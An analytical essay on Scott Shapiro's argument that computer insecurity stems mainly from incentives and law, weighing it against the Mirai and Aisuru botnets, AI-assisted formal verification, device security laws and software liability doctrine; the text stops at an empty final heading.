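# Scott J. Shapiro on the limits of technical fixes and the legal remedies for insecure computing

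## Scott Shapiro, his book and the terms he uses

Scott J. Shapiro is an American legal philosopher and a professor of law and philosophy at Yale. In his 2023 book on the history of computer hacking, he makes an argument largely about law. He holds that computers remain insecure mainly because of the rules and incentives under which people build and use them, so better engineering alone will not make them safe. Among other changes, he wants courts to hold software makers liable for carelessly written code.

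In *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* (2023), Shapiro describes building simple computers from spare chips as a boy, earning a computer science degree at Columbia and running a small database business, which he closed in the early 1990s, just as the World Wide Web appeared. By then he had a law degree from Yale and had returned to Columbia for a doctorate in philosophy, and for almost three decades he gave computing little serious thought. He took it up again after he and his Yale colleague Oona Hathaway wrote *The Internationalists*, a history of the efforts to outlaw war, and people kept asking him about cyberwar. To find an answer, he relearned two programming languages, sat in on a graduate course in operating systems and broke into the law school's website. He is the founding director of Yale's CyberSecurity Lab. According to TalksOnLaw's speaker profile, *Professor Scott J. Shapiro*, he also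 co-founded the Yale Legal AI Lab, and in 2024–25 he was special assistant for AI ethics to the chief AI officer of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security.

The book asks why the internet is still so insecure, how hackers do what they do, and what anyone can do about it. Shapiro works towards his answers through five hacks:

- In 1988 Robert Morris Jr., a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that he meant as an experiment and that crashed much of the early internet.
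- In the early 1990s a virus writer in Bulgaria, under the name Dark Avenger, built a tool that scrambled a virus's code each time it copied itself, so that antivirus software could not recognise it.
- In 2005 nude photographs of the celebrity Paris Hilton appeared online after a sixteen-year-old got into her T-Mobile account.
- In 2016 Fancy Bear, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, broke into the Democratic National Committee and leaked its emails.
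- Also in 2016, attackers used the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras, recorders and routers, to knock large websites offline.

Shapiro uses "hacking" to mean trying to defeat a security control. In *Scott Shapiro on the Technology and Philosophy of Hacking*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he explained that reading the email on an unlocked laptop isn't hacking, but tricking the owner into revealing a password is. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone defeat such a control, and it can be in an office routine as well as in a program. For example, the boy who targeted Hilton's phone called a T-Mobile office, said he was calling from headquarters, and asked for the username and password to the company's system, which the manager gave him.

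### Solutionism and the three kinds of code

The word solutionism comes from the critic Evgeny Morozov, who used it for the belief that technology can solve social problems. Shapiro's usual example is a line he attributes to the magazine *Wired UK*, roughly that anyone who wants to help Africa will find an app for that. He gave this example on IEEE Spectrum's *Fixing the Future*, a podcast for engineers. He thinks computer security is especially prone to solutionism because vendors are always selling a next-generation firewall that they promise will end the trouble.

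Shapiro opposes solutionism with two invented terms, downcode and upcode. Downcode is all the computer code below a typist's fingertips, including the microcode inside a chip, the driver for a printer, Windows, and the protocols that carry messages between machines. Upcode is whatever guides the person above the keyboard, such as habits, social norms, company policies, contracts and laws. For example, T-Mobile's log-in page was downcode, and the company's rules about who could have the password to it were upcode.

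Shapiro claims that "upcode shapes downcode". Windows 10 has about 50 million lines of code, and he explains their existence entirely in social terms. Programmers joined Microsoft because it was a prestigious employer, their managers told them what to write, and the company could pay them because the law gave it ownership of the result. On Mindscape, he added that downcode depends on what people feed into it. Even the best encryption does not protect a firm whose help desk gives out passwords.

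The last term he coined, metacode, covers the basic principles of computation, which Alan Turing set out in 1936 and which no patch can change. One is that computing is a physical process, so a computer gives off physical traces that an attacker can read. For example, a phone tips slightly with each tap, and an attacker can use its motion sensor readings to work out the passcode. Another principle is that strings of ones and zeros can express both instructions and data. This lets one laptop run any number of programs without rewiring, but it also lets an attacker slip in instructions where a machine expects data, as when a visitor types a database command into a website's name field and the badly written site runs it.

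The boundaries between the terms are loose, so they are best not treated as a strict classification. In the book, Shapiro counts the quirks of the human mind as upcode. In a later summary of it, he counts the mental shortcuts that make people fall for fraudulent emails as metacode, reasoning that brains are physical computers too and must save time and energy. This difference has little effect on his legal argument.

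### The Mirai botnet

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices that one operator commands. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how Mirai grew. The team recorded the traffic reaching a block of 4.7 million internet addresses over seven months and analyzed more than 1,000 samples of the malware. Mirai's probes carried a number that almost never occurs by chance, which let the team identify infected devices amid unrelated traffic.

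Mirai exploited the factory usernames and passwords on internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, which manufacturers printed in manuals that anyone could download. An infected device contacted internet addresses roughly at random, looking for others that accepted Telnet, an old protocol for logging in remotely. When one answered, the malware tried ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a list of 62. The passwords on the list included "admin", "123456" and "888888". If a pair worked, the malware sent the victim's address and password to a server, and a separate program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed the matching version of Mirai. The newly infected device then searched for others while it waited for commands. Switching a device off and on again removed the infection but did not change the factory password.

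Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. It held 11,000 devices within ten minutes and nearly 65,000 within twenty hours, and in September it settled at between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November. Bursztein (2017), in *Inside Mirai the infamous IoT Botnet*, a popular account by one of the study's co-authors, credits all 600,000 to default passwords, but the study's own timeline does not support this. Guessing passwords had been enough for the first few hundred thousand devices, but the jump to 600,000 depended on a variant that appeared on 26 November and exploited a programming flaw in the remote-management software of home routers.

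The operators used these devices for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send traffic to one target at once until it can no longer serve anyone. On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, about 35 times the average for attacks on the site since 2012. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, on 5,046 victims, many of them game servers.

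The attack that made the news overwhelmed Dyn, a New Hampshire company that helps browsers turn website names into numerical addresses, on 21 October 2016. It left Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and many other sites hard or impossible to reach for several hours.

Shapiro told IEEE Spectrum that three teenagers built Mirai to win customers for their Minecraft game servers and ended up cutting off the internet for many Americans. He is right about who built it, but someone else used it in the attack on Dyn that caused the outage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* records that in December 2017 Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, by then aged 20 and 21, pleaded guilty to creating and running the botnet. Jha had posted the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, three weeks before the outage,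 and other people were soon running their own versions. One of them, a minor at the time, later admitted to the October attack. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* (2020), he and others had wanted to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline, and the damage spread to Dyn and its other customers. Network evidence supports this, since the commands against Dyn came from a different cluster of control servers from the one behind the original botnet.

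In September 2018 a federal judge in Alaska sentenced each of the three to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service and ordered restitution of $127,000. They avoided prison because they had helped the FBI extensively with other cases, and the sentence required them to keep helping (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*, 2018). Shapiro considers this a good model for dealing with young offenders.

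In his terms, the downcode of the story is the open Telnet service, the log-in program, the malware and the router bug. The upcode includes the manufacturers' decision to ship devices with passwords that anyone could look up, and the owners' failure to change them, since few people worry about the security of a toaster. No rule prevented this, because laws on default passwords came after Mirai. Upcode also includes the attackers' incentives. A Minecraft host who knocks a rival offline can gain the rival's players, and Jha ran a firm selling protection against the kind of attack he was launching on Rutgers, his university. Metacode matters too, because a camera with a general-purpose computer inside can run an attack program as easily as its own.

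The password is hard to classify because it looks like downcode, a string of characters stored in a device, but is there because of a company's policy. Shapiro treats it as a failure of upcode, and the evidence supports him. Antonakakis and colleagues blame the outbreak mainly on the absence of security practices that makers of desktop software had worked out over the previous two decades, so nobody had to invent anything to stop Mirai in August 2016. The November surge fits his view less well because it came from an ordinary programming mistake. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers were hit hardest, dealt with it fairly quickly by sending its routers a patch. Shapiro could rightly reply that a policy of automatic updates is also upcode, but if every good engineering habit counts as upcode, the claim that insecurity is an upcode problem becomes very hard to refute.

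### Lessig's four regulators

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig compared computer code with other kinds of rules before Shapiro did. In his 1999 book, *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, he named four forces that regulate behaviour online: law, social norms, markets and code. Lippard (2026), in *Book Review*, complains that Shapiro's framework is little more than a simplified version of Lessig's, with the first three forces combined as upcode and the fourth renamed downcode. Jim Lippard, who worked as a developer of the Multics operating system in the 1980s, admires Shapiro's accounts of how the hacks worked but finds the framework "too simplistic".

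The two schemes do not quite match, because upcode also includes private conscience and the workings of the mind, which have no separate place among Lessig's four. Lessig's scheme lists what constrains a person online, while Shapiro's chiefly explains where bad code comes from. Two terms work well for that purpose, because anyone can check whether a machine or a person runs the code, and the distinction helps an investigator trace a faulty program back to the decision to release it.

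Shapiro's term "upcode" groups together norms, prices and statutes, which Lessig's vocabulary keeps separate. This is a drawback when someone has to choose a remedy. In the Mirai case the market failed because a hijacked camera goes on filming, so its owner hardly notices the attack on Dyn and has no reason to pay extra for a safer model. More public awareness would do little about that, but a fine on the manufacturer might do a good deal, because it makes carelessness more expensive.

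Shapiro's slogan also describes influence in only one direction, from people down to machines. Lessig counts code among the regulators because it also acts on people. For example, a camera that can't go online until its owner chooses a password changes the owner's behaviour more reliably than any leaflet. Bursztein wants device makers to be required to drop default passwords, install updates automatically and limit repeated log-in attempts. Each of these measures is downcode that upcode would make compulsory, and a lawmaker has to get both right.

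### Negligence, strict liability and advance regulation

Law can act on a manufacturer before or after damage occurs. If Dyn had sued a company whose cameras took part in the flood, it could have claimed negligence, which is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Dyn would then have had to show that a careful company would not have sold cameras with a password that anyone could look up. Under strict liability, which is legal responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness, the company's care would not have been a defense, but Dyn would still have had to prove that the cameras were defective and that the defect caused its losses.

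Advance regulation means duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as design rules, audits or licences. A ban on shared factory passwords is one of the simplest such rules, and an inspector can check that a camera complies before anyone uses it.

The difference matters in practice for Mirai because a lawsuit needs a defendant. Antonakakis and colleagues had scans of the whole internet, but could identify the type, model or maker of the device in only 31.5 per cent of their records from infected devices. A victim trying to work out whose cameras had attacked it would have had much less information.

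## Why Shapiro thinks technical fixes cannot be enough

Shapiro turns to the law because he thinks engineering has limits that more money cannot remove. Three of his reasons come from the theory of computing: instructions and data share the same symbols, computers are physical objects that leak information, and no program can find every vulnerability in every other program. His other reasons concern people. Incentives determine what code companies produce, and even sound code cannot protect a system if someone gives away the password.

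Shapiro concludes from this that perfect security is impossible, that technology alone is insufficient, and that legal and social fixes are the better investment. These are separate claims, since someone can accept that perfect security is impossible and still think that any additional money should go to engineers.

### Code and data in the same symbols

Turing, building on work by the logician Kurt Gödel, showed how to turn any instruction into a number, which is why ones and zeros can stand for instructions as well as data. On Mindscape, Shapiro contrasted computers based on this idea with ENIAC, a 1940s machine that a team of women had to reconfigure by hand for every new program.

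An attacker can exploit the shared symbols through the name field on a website's log-in page. Suppose the site finds accounts by pasting whatever a visitor types between the quotation marks of a database command, `find accounts where name = ' '`. Typing `Maria` brings up Maria's account. But if an attacker types `x' or '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x ends the name, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. The command now finds every account for which the name is x or 1 equals 1, and since 1 always equals 1, it finds all the accounts. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language used for database commands.

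Engineers have a reliable fix for this. The site first sends the database the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database interprets the command. The site sends the visitor's text only after that, and the database treats it purely as a name. The attacker's string then matches no account, and the computer running the database can still run any program its owner likes.

Shapiro sometimes overstates the limits of technical fixes. In a New York Times essay that the Khaleej Times reprinted, he describes a hack he teaches his students, in which an email attachment ending in ".txt" looks like plain text but runs hidden code when someone opens it. He argues that to eliminate the risk, engineers would have to stop computers from treating binary numbers as both code and data, and the result would no longer be a modern computer. But a program that only displays the characters in a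 file will not run them, even if they spell out code. The trick works only if the file is disguised or the viewer is flawed, and engineers can deal with either problem without changing the rest of the machine.

A weaker version of his point still holds. A large program takes in data at many places, programmers have to keep code and data apart at each one, and an attacker can exploit any place they miss. Lippard recommends using systems too limited to run arbitrary programs for as many jobs as possible, an approach from a research field called langsec. A thermostat doesn't need a general-purpose computer, but manufacturers often install one because it is cheap and convenient, not because computing theory requires it.

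### Leaks from physical machines

A computer takes time and electricity to do its work, and an attacker can measure both to infer what it is doing. Security researchers call this a side-channel attack. Shapiro compares it to a polygraph test, in which an examiner tries to learn what someone is thinking from their sweat and heart rate.

Timing is the easiest side channel to understand. A program might check a password one letter at a time and stop at the first wrong letter. It then takes very slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely enough can work out the first letter, then the second, and so on. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, but the attacker needs to try at most 8 × 26 = 208 of them. Each guess may take many repeated measurements. Power use can reveal secrets in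 a similar way, because a chip may draw slightly more current when it handles a 1 in a secret key than a 0.

Engineers can block some of these leaks too. A programmer can make the check compare all eight letters every time, and a phone maker can withhold motion readings from other apps while the owner types a passcode. Shapiro could rightly reply that each measure stops only a leak that somebody has thought of, and that every computer uses time and energy. But this matters little for everyday crime. None of the five hacks in his book relied on a physical leak, and such attacks often require the attacker to be near the device or already running software on it.

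### The limits of a perfect bug-finder

In the book's epilogue, Shapiro argues that nobody can write "a magic app that checks programs for vulnerabilities". His argument rests on the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. The usual modern version of Turing's proof starts from the assumption that someone has written a program, Halts, that always answers this correctly.

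1. Use Halts to write a second program, Contrary. It takes the text of any program and asks Halts whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
2. Now give Contrary its own text. If Halts answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs for ever. If Halts answers that it will run for ever, it stops.
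3. Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The same reasoning applies to vulnerabilities. Suppose a program called Checker could always tell whether another program has a vulnerability. For any program P, we could build a log-in page that first runs a sealed-off simulation of P. The page admits nobody while the simulation is running, but lets anyone in without a password if P ever stops. The page is therefore vulnerable if and only if P eventually stops, so Checker could solve the halting problem by inspecting the page. No program can solve the halting problem, so Checker cannot exist.

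Lippard accepts the proof but thinks little follows from it. It rules out a single program that is right about every program, but engineers can still find many bugs, remove whole classes of them and prove that particular systems are secure. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" avoids the contradiction. A programming language that checks every use of memory can prevent buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory, without anyone predicting what each program will do.

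Shapiro and Lippard also read the history differently. Shapiro describes the VAX VMM Security Kernel, an operating system built in a locked laboratory to earn A1, the US government's highest security rating. Its manufacturer, DEC, cancelled it during field tests in March 1990, after a decade of work. Lippard objects that Honeywell's SCOMP system had already earned an A1 rating in 1985, with a formally verified design, and that its operating system went on to run military-grade communications gateways. He makes a similar complaint about Multics, which he helped develop. Shapiro recounts how air force testers easily broke into it, but leaves out that its developers fixed the problems and that in 1985 it became the first operating system to earn a B2 rating, which is lower than A1.

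Lippard has the stronger argument. Engineers could verify the design of a real system forty years ago, so undecidability did not stop them from doing it more often. The obstacle was that the work was slow and expensive, and AI has recently changed that.

### What AI-written proofs cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is the best evidence for Lippard's view. The AI company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and check whether it crashes. These tests can try only a sample of the possible inputs. A 64-megabyte input contains more than 500 million ones and zeros, so the number of possible inputs of that size has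 over 160 million digits.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that, at each of 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof checker called Rocq verified the reasoning, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Claude. The project took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude, while writing them, found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

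Claude had to reason only about particular programs and could repair a program before proving it safe, so Turing's theorem did not prevent the proofs. Claude was unable to prove some targets.

The guarantee also depends on a simplified model of a computer. Anthropic modelled each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V chip, while most laptops and servers use other designs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) already presents a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish on x86, the chip family in most PCs.

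A more serious limit is that a program can be insecure without crashing. The log-in page that exposes every account runs without errors, and so does the password check that leaks information through its timing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such flaws, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These flaws rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone must write the rules down before anyone can prove that a program has no such flaws.

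Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof establishes only that a model of the program meets a particular specification. Now that AI can do much of the proving, they say, writing the specification is the bottleneck. With a good specification, AI can prove much more than that a program won't crash. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, matches the published standard, but no published standard settles which employees of a phone company should be able to look up a customer.

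Galois, another verification company, is more hopeful. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* predicts that security may come to depend on proving vulnerabilities absent instead of racing to patch them. That now looks realistic for memory errors, but much less so for rules that nobody has agreed on.

AI can also find bugs without proving anything about the code. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of its models may explain some of that rise. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than its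 predecessors at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library that other AI scanners had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

These results fit Lippard's argument, because they show that machines can find a great many bugs and that well-maintained code may have few left to find. They also lend Shapiro some support, because attackers can use the same ability. A flaw is therefore dangerous from the moment someone finds it until the owners of affected machines install the patch. Epoch AI expects that owners will have to patch much faster, and whether they do will depend on companies and their customers.

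### Incentives and cheaper tools

Shapiro argues that incentives come first partly by pointing to how little companies spend on security. In the essay, he cites figures for the median American company, which spends 10 per cent of its budget on information technology and 24 per cent of that on security, or 2.4 per cent of the total. He thinks companies spend so little because the law rarely punishes them for data breaches. The 2.4 per cent figure alone doesn't show that companies spend too little, since that depends on how much harm further spending would prevent and who suffers it.

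Shapiro has better evidence about attackers. On the Mindscape podcast, he explained that many viruses of the early 1990s came from Bulgaria because the country, which had been the Silicon Valley of the Eastern bloc, had trained many excellent young engineers who then could not find suitable work. Some of them wrote viruses for fun. Flaws in DOS, the operating system of the time, do not explain why Bulgaria produced more viruses than other countries.

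Even if incentives decide what code companies write, cheaper tools can change those incentives, as legal penalties such as fines can, by making code less expensive to secure. A company that would never pay experts for years of verification might pay for a few weeks of an AI model's time.

Better technical tools may not change the situation enough. astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, warns that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists, and that this inertia could persist after the technical obstacles are gone. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, points out that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding on its own which critical software to defend first. If it misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital, the people harmed will have had no say in that decision. Shapiro's claim holds up well here, because a better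 tool does not give anyone a reason to use it to protect strangers.

### Passwords that people give away

Shapiro's last reason is that good code can't help a company whose staff hand over the data it relies on. His main example is the Paris Hilton hack, for which the press guessed at technical explanations at the time. In Marshall's *Author Scott J. Shapiro explains the role of 'upcode' in famous hacks*, an interview for the password-manager company 1Password, Shapiro recalls that the New York Times suggested a Bluetooth attack, although her phone had no Bluetooth.

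Shapiro eventually tracked down the hacker, Cameron LaCroix, who explained how he had done it. LaCroix knew from television commercials that Hilton used T-Mobile. He used the password that the manager had given him to look up her phone number in the company's system. He still needed a way into her files, which were stored online because she used an early smartphone called a Sidekick. T-Mobile's website treated anyone who registered from a Sidekick as a genuine customer. LaCroix set his browser to identify itself as a Sidekick's, entered Hilton's number and received all her data.

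The manager's mistake gave LaCroix only a phone number. He got the photographs through a badly designed website. Shapiro may be right to blame both failures on T-Mobile's hurry to win customers, but the website's code wasn't sound, and an engineer could have fixed it without retraining any managers.

The Fancy Bear attack is a clearer example. Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign required a second proof of identity as well as a password, and the Russian hackers at first failed to get in. They then targeted the personal accounts of senior staff. John Podesta, the campaign's chairman, received a fake Google warning telling him to change his password. He asked a technical adviser, who replied that the email was legitimate but later said he had meant to write "not legitimate". Podesta followed the email's instructions and so gave his password to Russian military intelligence.

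Passkeys are a technical fix for this weakness. When someone sets one up, their phone or laptop creates two linked keys, sends one to the website and keeps the other secret. To log them in, the website sends a random number, the device signs it with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the key it received. The device ties the secret key to the website's true address, so a fake Google page gets nothing it can use. The owner never sees the secret key, so they cannot read it out to a caller.

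Technical fixes can sometimes make up for human weakness. A passkey would probably have saved Podesta if Google had stopped accepting his old password. It would also have kept the T-Mobile manager from giving LaCroix a log-in over the phone. LaCroix could still have asked the manager to look up the number or to register a new device in a colleague's name, and only a sensible office routine would have prevented that. In the interview, 1Password's Matt Davey suggested that passkeys might solve "a chunk of the problem". His company has an interest in saying so, but the way passkeys work supports his claim.

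### Whether law is the better investment

The arguments from computing theory support the claim that perfect security is impossible, if that means security against every attack on every system. This matters little in practice. Commenters under Slashdot's *Is Cybersecurity an Unsolvable Problem?* pointed out that defenders need only make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, and Shapiro largely agrees. He told 1Password that a device being hackable "doesn't mean that it's going to be hacked", because most criminals want money and can't get any from most devices.

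He is also right that technology alone is not enough, because someone has to write the specification, pay for the proof, install the patch and decide what the help desk may tell a caller.

Neither claim shows that legal and social fixes are the better investment. Suppose that hacking costs a country $100 billion a year, and that $1 billion spent on better tools would prevent $5 billion of the damage, while $1 billion spent on new rules would prevent $3 billion. Security would still be imperfect and technology insufficient, but the tools would be the better investment. The rules would be better if the two results were reversed, so only evidence about costs and effects can settle the question.

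On Mindscape, Shapiro called changing the rules "much more efficient, cost-effective", but he gave no figures. Some of his proposals look cheap. Britain and the Netherlands use competitions and mentoring to steer young hackers into legitimate work, and he argues that each one who switches sides removes an attacker and adds a defender. Judging whether this beats spending the same money on software would require knowing how many of them would have given up crime anyway.

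Shapiro ends the essay by conceding that "neither technology nor regulation is a panacea". In his summary of the book, he adds that lawmakers must weigh costs and benefits before they change any rule, since attackers adapt to new rules as they do to new software. He offers almost no legal remedy for spying between governments. He told IEEE Spectrum that such spying will never go away, because countries accept it as normal and the United States does more of it than anyone. A target of Fancy Bear therefore has to rely mostly on technical defences and careful staff.

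## Rules for device makers and liability for software makers

Shapiro offers more remedies for ordinary crime than for spying. He wants courts to make software companies pay for carelessly built products. He also wants security rules for connected devices, real penalties for data breaches, and programmes like the British and Dutch ones that steer young hackers into legal work. He thinks anyone who opens a cryptocurrency account should have to show the identification a bank would require. In the essay that the Khaleej Times reprinted, he points out that US law already requires such checks from most cryptocurrency companies but exempts certain brokers, which cybercriminals therefore prefer. Of these remedies, device rules and liability most directly affect the code that companies write.

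### What the device laws require

Shapiro's main example of a successful rule is California's SB 327, in force since January 2020. In Marshall's interview, he said it had "essentially eliminated the problem" of default passwords, at least in the United States, because California's market is so large that its rules affect what companies sell in the rest of the country. He described the law as making users change their passwords, but it places the duty on manufacturers.

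The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires every connected device sold in the state to have "a reasonable security feature or features" suited to its function and the information it handles. If people can log in to the device from outside the local network, the manufacturer can meet this standard by giving each unit its own password or by requiring the owner to set up a new log-in before first use. A later amendment, which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025), lets manufacturers comply instead if the device passes an outside check and carries a security label that follows federal criteria.

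The law does not require security updates. A company that buys finished cameras and puts its own brand on them doesn't count as a manufacturer, and a shop that sells them has no duties under the law. It sets no fine, and only the state attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce it, so a victim like Dyn could not sue under it.

Britain's rules, in force since April 2024, are more specific. Each device must have its own password or let the owner choose one. The manufacturer must also publish a contact for people who find flaws and state how long it will supply security updates, though it may choose a short period. Importers and distributors have duties too. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

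The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and covers software as well as devices. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of the act applies from December 2027, when manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will also have to fix new vulnerabilities for as long as people can expect to use the product, normally at least five years. The duty to supply fixes matters because a password rule would not have removed the router bug behind Mirai's November surge.

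### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

American homes have supplied a great many devices to recent botnets, which suggests that the California law did not eliminate the problem.

Aisuru, at first the largest of these botnets, appeared in 2024, and its operators built it from the leaked Mirai code. According to the blog KrebsOnSecurity (2025), Aisuru sent 29.6 terabits per second at a test server on 6 October 2025, about 47 times the traffic that Mirai had sent at the blog in 2016. Two days later it attacked a company that protects Minecraft servers, and 11 of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic were American. Because that ranking measures traffic, fast American connections may make the country's share of infected devices look larger than it is. KrebsOnSecurity estimated that the whole botnet had 300,000 devices, while *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025)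 estimated one to four million.

Better evidence on where infected devices are located came in March 2026, when American, Canadian and German authorities moved against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) put the total at more than three million infected devices, with hundreds of thousands in the United States. The total is at least ten times what Mirai held for much of autumn 2016. The problem has clearly not gone away, though the share of devices that attackers control may have fallen, since people own far more connected devices now.

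Aisuru's operators mostly captured routers, cameras and video recorders that ran outdated software or still had their factory settings. Attackers were therefore still getting in through default settings more than five years after the California law took effect. A unique password does not protect against the operators' other reported methods. They reportedly exploited flaws that the manufacturers did not know about, and in April 2025, according to sources of the Chinese security firm XLab, they broke into the server that distributed updates for Totolink, a maker of cheap routers.

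KrebsOnSecurity (2026) explains that Kimwolf, a variant of Aisuru, bypassed home routers by using residential proxy networks, which rent out ordinary people's internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from a home. The proxy software is often hidden in a phone app or a cheap gadget. These networks normally block traffic to other devices in the same home, but Kimwolf's operators got around this by registering domain names that pointed to addresses inside the home network. They then looked for devices on which the manufacturer had left a factory testing tool switched on that accepted commands from anyone on the network without a password.

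The security firm Synthient counted more than two million Kimwolf infections, concentrated in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States. Two-thirds of the infected devices were Android TV boxes with no security built in. California's password clause covers only log-ins from outside the local network, so it did not clearly apply to these boxes. The general duty to include a reasonable security feature did apply, and a box that accepts commands from any device on the network would seem to breach it. Enforcement was probably the weak point. Third-party merchants sold such boxes under obscure brand names on the websites of Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart. A Californian prosecutor might never find the manufacturer, and the law put no duty on the websites. Under the British approach, a regulator can at least fine an importer or distributor.

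Arresting botnet operators helps less than one might expect. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that when the authorities shut down a rival botnet in August 2025, Aisuru took over many of its devices. He added that a cleaned device is usually reinfected within minutes. After the March 2026 operation, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that several new botnets were already copying Kimwolf's method and competing for the same devices. In August 2026, Poireault (2026) described another descendant of Mirai in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*.

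More hopefully, The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) reports that attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third. It suggests that the March operation probably caused the drop. But the timing fits poorly, since the security company Cloudflare (2026) reported that attacks of this size had risen sharply in the first half of the year. Smaller attacks, which people can order from websites for a fee, kept rising.

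Rules for new products also do nothing about old ones. In December 2026, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* that attackers were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment. Some of the routers and cameras in today's botnets may predate the California law. The law may well have made newer cameras from established brands safer, and we can't tell from the size of the botnets how many more devices would have been vulnerable without it. Even so, Shapiro's claim is too strong, especially for cheap imports whose makers face little risk from California prosecutors.

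### The economic loss rule

Shapiro's more general remedy is to hold companies financially responsible when they negligently build insecure software. In 2023 he told Syed, in *Living in a World of Cyber Threats and God Bots*, that "companies do only what they are forced to do". He argued that breaches have become so common that they no longer damage a company's reputation, and that only liability can change how companies handle data.

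The small security budgets Shapiro cites in support, roughly 2 per cent, are what ordinary companies spend on protecting themselves, and most of these companies buy their software from someone else. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much software makers spend on writing secure code. It better fits another of his complaints, that customers pay security firms to guard against flaws the makers should have prevented.

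The main legal obstacle to suing software makers in American courts is the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial harm. Shapiro pointed to this distinction between physical and economic harm when IEEE Spectrum asked him why someone who falls off a faulty ladder can sue while the victim of faulty software can't. A hacked business usually loses money and data, without physical injury to anyone.

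*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025) gives two reasons for the rule. Between strangers, it keeps one careless act from creating unlimited liability. If a botnet takes down Dyn, thousands of online shops lose sales, then their suppliers lose orders, and liability has no obvious stopping point. Between a buyer and a seller, judges prefer to let the contract settle who pays when a product fails.

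There are exceptions. Courts have let cases proceed when faulty software led to physical harm, as when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. Professionals such as lawyers can be liable to clients for financial losses caused by malpractice. The rule also varies by state. When customers sued the retailer Target over a data breach, a federal court examined the rule in eleven states and found that it did not automatically block the claims in six of them.

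Even where the rule does not apply, the software licence usually waives the maker's liability. Musser notes that courts routinely enforce these waivers, including in contracts the customer had no chance to negotiate. Shapiro therefore slightly overstates when he says that victims can't sue, but in practice they rarely recover anything.

Shapiro also understates what regulators can do. He told Syed that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, which doesn't address insecurity itself. But in 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that some poor security can count as an unfair business practice even without a misleading claim. The commission has penalised companies after breaches, though Musser points out that these cases do not compensate the victims.

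### When the threat of a lawsuit works

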